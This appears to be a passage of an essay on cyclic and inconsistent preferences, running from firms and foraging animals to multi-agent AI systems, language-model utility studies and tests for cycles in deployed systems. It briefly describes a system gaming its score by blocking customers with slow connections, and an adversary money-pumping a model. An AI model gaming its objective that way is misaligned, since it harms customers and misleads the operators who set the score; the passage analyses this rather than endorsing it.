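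*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) presents a third model, in which no firm tries to maximise anything. Firms enter an industry one after another, each with a randomly chosen output that never changes, and leave when their accumulated profits turn negative. If entry is cheap and each firm is small compared with the market, almost all the firms left after a long time produce the most profitable amount and have the best technology and market conditions. Selection can produce this result because new firms keep arriving with every possible level of output, including the best one. But competition can't select firms that check the side effects of their remedies if no firm in the industry ever tries doing so.

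These models give different results mainly because a run of bad luck can ruin a firm in Dutta and Radner's model. Survival there depends on how much capital the firm holds in reserve, and a firm that maximises profits holds too little. In Blume and Easley's model, a firm may shrink but luck never ruins it, so its survival depends on how fast it grows.

Dutta and Radner include the dividend decision in what they mean by maximising, while Blume and Easley leave it to the owner and ask only whether the firm makes the most of the money it keeps. So their results are compatible, and an owner who takes out too much can lose the firm in either model.

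None of the three models includes a firm with several goals. But they suggest that selection would work against the losing run, because it leaves a firm with less of everything it could use to grow or survive.

### Cyclic choices that maximise fitness

Evolution selects animals for fitness, the number of descendants they leave. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that an animal that maximises its fitness can still have cyclic preferences about food, because an option available now may also affect what the animal can expect later.

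For example, suppose a bird finds two pieces of food and has to choose which to eat first. It could gain 1 unit of energy per minute elsewhere, so a food that provides 12 units and takes 6 minutes to eat gives it 6 more units than it would have gained elsewhere in that time.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Extra energy | How long it stays if left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grub | 4 | 2 | 2 | gone at once |
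| Nut | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 minutes |
| Frog | 9 | 5 | 4 | gone at once |

When the bird finds a grub and a nut, it should eat the grub first, because the nut will still be there two minutes later. It then gains 2 + 6 = 8 extra units, compared with 6 if it starts with the nut. When it finds a nut and a frog, it can have only one, because the frog would escape while it ate the nut, and the nut would be gone by the time it finished the frog. It should take the nut, which is worth more. When it finds a frog and a grub, it can again have only one and should take the frog. So it chooses grub over nut, nut over frog and frog over grub.

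This bird has a utility function, which is its total energy. Its choices look cyclic only to someone who records which food it picks up first and ignores what it eats next. If a trader took away whatever the bird left behind, a bird that understood this would choose the nut over the grub, and its cycle would disappear. A bird that had evolved a fixed habit of taking the grub could lose out, but selection would not have acted against that habit if the species had never met such traders.

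The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* uses an analogy to explain a later model by McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston. A property developer renovates one house at a time, and some houses take longer than others. The developer would choose house B if only A and B were for sale, but a third house on the market could make it better to buy A.

This doesn't excuse the turn-taking firm, because, unlike the bird, it has gained nothing by the time it returns to (9, 10).

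Consistent choices seem more common in animals than cyclic ones, though experiments have found both. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* (2023) lists reports of consistent choices between pairs of options in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies and slime moulds. In one report, male fruit flies chose between females from ten inbred strains, and their preferences ranked all ten in a single order. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (2017) links such choices to having more offspring.

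By contrast, *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (2019) reports a full cycle of preferences in the same species of worm. The worms preferred the first of three odours to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The researchers ruled out the explanation that different worms had different orders of preference. But they had searched for doses that produced a cycle, much as Tversky chose gambles to produce one, so their result doesn't show that worms often meet such choices in the soil.

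### Whether a simpler rule would do better

Showing that an odd-looking rule can be useful doesn't show that evolution would produce it, because some simpler rule might do better. Halpern and Seeman (2016), in *Is state-dependent valuation more adaptive than simpler rules?*, raised this objection to a 2012 model that McNamara, Trimmer and Houston built to explain why starlings prefer a food source they learned about while hungry.

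In the model, an animal has to survive a winter of 500 steps. It can store up to 10 units of energy, uses 1 unit at each step and dies if it runs out. At half of the steps it can choose between a risky and a safe source of food, and at the others the source is random. The animal can't see whether the environment is good or sparse, and at each step there is a 2% chance that the environment switches from one to the other.

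| Source | Average food per step, good environment | Average food per step, sparse environment |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Safe | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The animal in McNamara and colleagues' model keeps a running estimate of each food source's value and gives more weight to food it gets when hungry. A unit of food found when the animal's reserves are at 1 counts about five times as much as one found when they are at 9. Halpern and Seeman simulated 100,000 winters, and this animal survived just under 80% of them.

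An animal that always chose the safe source survived almost 91% of the time, about as often as one that could see the state of the environment. A third animal, using a rule with only two settings, switched to the risky source after getting 2 units there and back to the safe one after getting none. It survived over 85% of the time.

Playing safe isn't always the best simple rule. In a harsher setting, where the safe source always provided 1.1 units on average and the animal could choose at 90% of the steps, the animal with two settings survived 74% of winters and the one that played safe survived 70%. The animal that gave extra weight to food found while hungry survived about 5%.

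These simple rules have an advantage because they specify from the start which source is safe, which an animal in a new place might have to learn. Halpern and Seeman suggest that real animals may combine the two approaches. But their objection also applies to defences of turn-taking. The turn-taking firm may do better than a firm that does nothing, but it would also have to do better than firms that follow other simple rules, such as refusing any remedy that takes away more than it adds.

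### How large a loss selection needs

A difference between 80% and 91% survival is very large by evolutionary standards. If two types of animal start out equally common and the survivors of each have the same number of young, the type with 80% survival will fall from half the population to 7% in 20 winters. A type that is 1% less likely to survive than its rival would take over 250 winters to become as rare. In a small population, luck could easily outweigh this disadvantage.

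Selection among firms can also be slow. Suppose two firms each start with $100 million of capital, and every $100 million of capital brings in $100 million of sales a year at a cost of $90 million. Both reinvest all their profits. If one has a habit that adds 6% to its costs, it grows by 4.6% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 20 years, it has 27% of their combined capital. But if the habit adds that 6% in only one year in ten, the firm still has over 47%. By then, the market may have changed enough for a different habit to matter more.

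Some habits do so little harm that selection would barely act against them. People seem to have one that resembles switching to whichever goal is failing. In *The Worst-First Heuristic*, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022) studied projects that succeed only if two independent things both go right, and found that people put too much effort into whichever is less likely to go right.

Suppose a firm's new product will succeed only if the design works (probability 0.3) and customers like it (probability 0.6). The chance of success is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Raising the design's probability by 0.05 gives 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21, a gain of 0.03. Raising the probability that customers like it by 0.15 gives 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225, a gain of 0.045. A manager who always worked on the less likely condition would choose the first improvement, even though the second is better.

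Still, working on the weaker link is a sensible habit. Each point added to the weaker probability raises the overall probability by 0.6 of a point, while each point added to the stronger one raises it by only 0.3. The weaker link is therefore the right one to work on unless the improvement to the stronger link would be more than twice as large.

Lewis and colleagues ran nine experiments with 3,653 people. In the first, 252 people saw eight lotteries, each paying a bonus of up to $1 if two requirements were both met. They could make one of the requirements more likely to be met by typing "ab" over and over. The researchers matched the lotteries so that improving the less likely requirement raised the chance of winning by almost exactly as much as improving the more likely one. People agreed to type 59% of the time for the less likely requirement and 49% of the time for the more likely one.

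In the second experiment, the researchers added 1 to 4 percentage points to the stronger link's improvement, which made it the better choice. People were still 5 to 9 percentage points less likely to work for it. In another experiment, the computer displayed the overall chance of winning before and after each improvement, and a smaller bias of about 5 percentage points remained.

People's choices also depended on how the researchers described the options. When asked which link of a lottery to improve, 64% chose the weaker one, but people split evenly when asked to pick between the two resulting lotteries, which is mathematically the same choice. No utility function over the lotteries' outcomes can account for a preference that depends on the description.

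The researchers excluded many participants for misunderstanding the instructions or rushing. In the second experiment they aimed to recruit 600 people and kept 248. Those who paid less attention tended to favour the stronger link, apparently because its improvement was a bigger number. So the bias towards the weaker link may be typical only of people who think about the problem. It doesn't seem confined to online lotteries, though, because a group of working managers showed it in a hypothetical business decision.

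These people lost almost nothing by it. In the second experiment, the weaker probability was between 10% and 30%, so the extra 1 to 4 points on the stronger link raised the overall chance of winning by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. With a prize of at most $1, the mistake cost about a cent at most. When the options were exactly equivalent, being inconsistent cost nothing, and selection can't remove an inconsistency that has no consequences.

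### When turn-taking would survive

The turn-taking firm's mistakes have larger consequences, but avoiding them also has a drawback. Suppose wear and tear keeps creating small shortfalls, and the firm responds to each with a pair of remedies, one for each goal. A good pair adds a point to each goal, and a bad pair takes a point off each. One rival refuses every remedy, as the veto firm would. Another checks each pair's effect and uses only the good ones, but each check takes the equivalent of 0.3 points off each goal.

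If a fraction q of the pairs are good, the turn-taking firm gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on each goal per pair. The firm that refuses gains nothing, and the firm that checks gains q − 0.3.

| Share of pairs that are good | Turn-taking | Refusing | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

Turn-taking beats refusing when more than half of the pairs are good. It beats checking when fewer than 30% are bad, because checking saves a point only when a pair is bad but loses 0.3 points every time. If checking lost fewer points, the checking firm would win more often, and if it lost none, the firm would never do worse than the turn-taking one.

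So selection would remove turn-taking where harmful remedies are common, the losses are large enough to affect growth or survival, and some rival can spot the harm with little effort. Turn-taking would survive where remedies rarely have side effects, or where every firm in the industry does it. Selection could favour turn-taking where checking takes a lot of effort or where neglect is the main danger, as in Radner's model of putting out fires.

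Even where turn-taking loses, the winner may still switch between goals and check only whether each remedy does more harm than good. Selection would then favor a complete ranking of every combination of delivery and cost only if a rival with such a ranking gained enough from it to outweigh the effort of working it out.

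## What this implies for AI systems built from separate parts

In his 2008 talk, Steve Omohundro predicted that capable AI systems would come to act as consistent maximisers of expected utility. He argued that inconsistency wastes resources, and that a system that noticed the waste would want those resources for its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on fruit trades supports the same forecast.

The forecast is easiest to apply to a system that has one set of goals and can revise its own rules. But many AI systems consist of several models, each with its own goal or check, and it may be that none of them tracks the losses of the whole system. The system can then cycle through the same options even if each part is a consistent maximiser. The forecast holds for such a system only if somebody or something notices the loss and changes how the parts combine. Even then, the new arrangement need not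 amount to a utility function, because a rule against accepting anything worse than an option already given up would also prevent sure losses.

### A website run by two agents

Suppose two AI agents manage an online shop's website. The speed agent's goal is for pages to load within 300 milliseconds, and the cost agent's goal is to keep the server bill at or below $1,000 a day. Each server costs $100 a day. With 10 servers, pages take 320 milliseconds to load, and with 11 they take 290.

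To make the agents take turns, the shop writes a short program that checks both targets every hour and lets whichever agent is missing its target make one change. With 10 servers, the shop misses its speed target, so the speed agent adds one. With 11, the bill is $1,100, which is over the cost target, so the cost agent removes one. The system makes 24 changes a day, and 12 of them are additions. If the cloud provider charges $2 to set up a server and neither agent tracks that fee, the shop pays the provider $24 a day for nothing, even though the provider doesn't know about the cycle.

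If the shop gives each agent a veto, the program makes a change only when both approve. The system then stays at 10 servers, and the shop pays no set-up fees. But if a sale begins and loading time rises to 900 milliseconds, the cost agent still blocks any spending above $1,000, and the shop loses customers all day.

To build a shared measure of value, the shop puts a price on delay, say $3 a day for each millisecond above 300, and has the system minimise the total of the server bill and the price of the delay. The total is $1,060 with 10 servers and $1,100 with 11, so the system stays at 10. During the sale, the total with 10 servers would be $2,800. If 20 servers would bring loading time down to 300 milliseconds, the total would be $2,000, so the system goes up to 20.

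This last system has a utility function, which is the negative of its score. The system fails if the score leaves something out. For example, it could lower the average loading time by blocking customers with slow connections, because the score doesn't count the lost sales.

### Aiming for a range

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent designed to avoid maximising, partly because of problems like this. The user gives the agent several measures and a range of acceptable totals, called an aspiration set. In one example, someone wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the measures into one score. It only ensures that its expected totals fall inside the range.

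The agent needs a model of its environment that gives the probability of every result of every action. It then works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it estimates which average totals it could reach from each situation. With two measures, the estimate is a triangle whose corners are the average totals of three fixed plans.
2. At each step, it picks one action by whatever criteria the designer likes. It also picks one action in the direction of each corner, to act as counterweights.
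3. For each of these actions, it shifts the acceptable range, and shrinks it if necessary, until the range fits inside the totals it could still reach after that action.
4. It chooses probabilities for the actions so that the shifted ranges average out to something inside the original range. It makes the freely chosen action as likely as it can.
5. It draws an action at random, remembers the range that goes with it, and adjusts that range to the situation that results. Then it repeats the process.

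Suppose a warehouse agent has to finish the week with 50 boxes on average. It would prefer to place a large order, which would leave it with at least 70. A small order would leave it with at most 40. It places the large order with probability 1/3 and then aims for 70. Otherwise it places the small order and aims for 40. The average is 1/3 × 70 + 2/3 × 40 = 50.

If the range is achievable and the agent's model is correct, this method always meets the range on average, but the warehouse never actually has 50 boxes. An average like this wouldn't help Simon's Hugo, who can't make up for starving this week by eating twice as much next week. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the totals vary less.

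No expected-utility function over final stocks can describe the warehouse agent. It counts a plan that gives 40 boxes and a plan that gives 70 boxes as failures, but it counts a suitable gamble between them as a success. A gamble's expected utility can't be higher than the utilities of both its outcomes. The agent therefore breaks the independence axiom, as did the firm that counted a target as met at 99%.

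A utility function over whole plans does fit the agent. Each plan's score is minus the distance between its average total and the acceptable range. But every plan within the range scores zero, so we can't use the function to predict which of them the agent will follow. The agent also passes the no-cycle test, but only because Dima and colleagues assume that no situation ever recurs.

A trader could still take some of the agent's money. If ten pieces of fruit normally cost €6, the trader could charge €10, and the agent could pay it and still do what the user asked. The designer could prevent this by telling the agent to favour low prices when it picks actions freely. The range limits the loss, because the agent won't pay more than €10 on average.

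### Whether language models have a single ranking

The best-known evidence for the forecast comes from language models, which learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome's value varies randomly around an average. The probability that a model picks x over y is

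Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average value, σ² measures how much the value varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 84% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better its fitted function predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the model's preferences among three randomly drawn outcomes formed a cycle. A model choosing at random would have a cycle in 25% of cases, and the largest models had one in fewer than 1%. More capable models also valued gambles at closer to the average value of the prizes. These results fit the forecast. But 500 outcomes contain over 20 million sets of three, so a rate of 0.5% would leave about 100,000 cycles, and a trader would need only one to exploit the model.

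Stricter tests have found more inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven models on four tasks, including choosing the funnier of two jokes and choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit. If a model has a single ranking and makes the same kind of random error about every item, its choices must follow a rule. For example, if it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule on every task, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

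A model can break the rule and still have a single ranking, because some values may vary more than others, as Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. Suppose three outcomes have average values of 2, 1 and 0, and only the first varies, with a standard deviation of 3. The model would pick the first over the second 63% of the time, the second over the third every time, and the first over the third only 75% of the time. These choices break the rule, although the averages rank all three outcomes. But GPT-OSS 20B's cycle can't arise this way, because under the formula a model always picks the outcome with the higher average more than half the time.

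Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model may behave like a group of voters, because it learns from text by millions of people with different values. In their tests, a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one ranking did. But some of the disagreement among the rankings was just confusion. For example, one ranking they inferred for DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver 41st in population among 50 American cities, while two others put it third. For the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models.

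The comparison with voters matters for any system that combines its parts by majority vote. Suppose three models rank plans P, Q and R from best to worst. The first ranks them P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. P then beats Q by two votes to one, Q beats R by two to one, and R beats P by two to one. Each model is consistent, but a system that always switched to the plan with more votes would cycle through the three plans forever.

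Even a model that ranks options consistently can be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a customer to six models and asked what the customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the customer indifferent between it and another. Suppose a model answers that flight M is worth $50 more to the customer than flight A, and flight B $10 more than M, but that B is worth only $30 more than A. These answers all fit a ranking of B first, M second and A last. But an agent that relied on them would pay $60 to switch from A to B by way of M, then accept $30 to switch directly back to A, losing $30 each time it repeated the cycle. Ford and colleagues found large and persistent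 inconsistencies of this general kind, particularly between the prices given for single items and the price differences given for pairs.

Results also depend on how researchers set up the choice. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) used 12 sets of moral dilemmas that differed in severity and presentation order. Most of the models' choices fitted a single ranking, but no model's choices fitted one in all 12 sets. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' investment choices were consistent about economic matters but could change with irrelevant features of the menu.

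A system built from several copies of one model, each with its own role, may be less consistent than the model alone. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recounts, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 for consistency when it divided budgets between two goods. But Wen found in 2025 that giving models roles such as economist or biotechnology expert substantially reduced their consistency.

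### Whether the ranking guides what models do

A utility function that predicts answers to a questionnaire may not predict anything else. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the ranking holds outside forced choices, though the open questions still tested only stated choices.

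Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted a utility function to the choices of seven models, and it predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

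The entries with the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which was no better than chance. The judges could detect extra effort, since entries won 76.8% of the time when the researchers simply urged the model to do well. The model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, but the result still makes it harder to infer from a consistent ranking that a model is pursuing what it ranks highest.

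### Keeping several needs within bounds

Goal switching matters most in long tasks. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues built learning agents that had to keep several bodily needs near their targets in a simulated world. Agents with a separate module for each need did this better than agents that learned from one combined measure of success, especially as the number of needs grew. Researchers have since given similar tasks to language models.

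In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in several simulations, running each model ten times per simulation for 100 steps each time. In one simulation, the model had to keep a single level near its target while the level drifted at random, and both models mostly managed this. In another, the model had to keep two independent levels near their targets of 100 each. Both models often did well for a while and then kept raising one level far beyond its target.

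In the most extreme run described, GPT-4o mini ended with one level almost 11,000 points above its target. At step 99 it added another 325 units to that level. Under the scoring rules, this consumption earned 325 points while the penalty for the excess was about 110,000 points, and both figures were available to the model.

Another simulation rewarded progress on two goals, and each extra unit put into the same goal earned a smaller reward. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten of its units into the first goal at almost every step and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. On the last step, putting those ten units into the second goal would have earned nearly seven times the reward. A model that worked on whichever goal was behind would have done far better.

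These failures don't support any of the three views well. The models neither maximised the rewards they received nor switched to the failing goal. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including a tendency to repeat earlier actions and training that adds rewards together in a way that favours concentrating on one goal. They report examples of failures but no overall rates. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

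### Whether more capable models make more consistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of consistency. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ. If the correct answer is 10 and a model always answers 8, its squared error is 4, all from bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, its squared error is still 4, but all from variance. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal would have errors that were mostly bias.

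As models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their error. This held even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The most capable models in the study date from 2025.

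Averaging several attempts reduced the variance. For example, if bias² is 1 and variance is 4, variance makes up 80% of the error. Averaging four independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 50%. A group of copies can therefore be more consistent than a single copy, at least when they only have to produce an answer. Averaging can't correct an irreversible action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

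These results count against the forecast that more capable systems will reliably act on a single goal, but they don't show that models have cyclic preferences. A model's answers can vary without forming a cycle, and the shop's turn-taking program cycles with no randomness.

### Human control above finishing a task

Some developers want to fix the order of a system's goals in advance. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

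If the system can tell for certain whether an action breaks a rule, this order works like one of Mandler and colleagues' checklists, so the system's choices fit a utility function as long as the order stays the same.

Risk makes the order harder to apply, as it did for the firm that put on-time delivery strictly ahead of cost. If the builder lets the system ignore risks below some limit, some part of the system still has to add up those risks. With 100 agents that each accept an independent 0.1% risk of breaking a rule, the chance that at least one breaks it is about 9.5%.

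### Which pressures would remove a cycle

Training is the pressure most like selection. It adjusts a model towards whatever scores well in the situations it meets during training, so it removes a cycle only if the cycle lowers that score. If the shop trained its two agents separately, one on loading time and the other on the bill, the cycle would lower neither agent's score. Training them together on the bill plus the price of delay would penalize the cycle. But the shop would have to write that shared measure before training began, rather than getting it from a trader who had exploited the agents.

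Customers discourage inconsistency as a market does, but slowly. The shop's cycle adds $24 to a daily bill of over $1,000, which a manager may not notice. Customers of a chatbot have even less reason to object, because each normally sees only one answer to a question and doesn't find out if the model would rank the same options differently for the next customer.

An adversary most resembles the trader in the money-pump argument, because it can choose which offers to make, test them on its own copy of the model, and repeat whatever works. A model that has no record of earlier conversations is an easy target, since it can't know to refuse things worse than what it has already given up. But the adversary can profit only if the system controls money or something else of value, and the developer can limit the damage with a spending cap or a shared log of trades, without giving the system a utility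 function.

### A test for a deployed system

To look for a cycle in the shop's system, a tester would first decide which features define a situation, such as loading time, the bill and set-up fees. Otherwise the builder could explain away any cycle by adding another feature afterwards. The tester would then simulate the whole system, including the program that combines the two agents, because testing each agent alone would miss the cycle.

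The tester would start the copy in each situation many times and record which changes it made. Language models can be sensitive to the wording, order and labels of their options, so the tester should vary all three, as Chawla and colleagues did. The tester would then draw an arrow for each change the system usually made and check whether the arrows form a cycle. For agents that put prices on things, the tester could compare the price of a direct exchange with the sum of the prices along a longer route, as Ford and colleagues did.

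After finding a cycle, the tester would still need to check whether it costs the system money. The tester could run the system for a simulated day, charge a small fee for each change, and see whether it kept paying. Dividing the loss by what the system spent would give a figure similar to the index Kader estimated for shoppers. The shop would lose $24 out of about $1,074, or 2.2%.

The tester should repeat all this whenever the shop replaces one of the models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the results of consistency tests on language models depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about. A new speed agent that adds two servers at a time could create a cycle that the old one did not.
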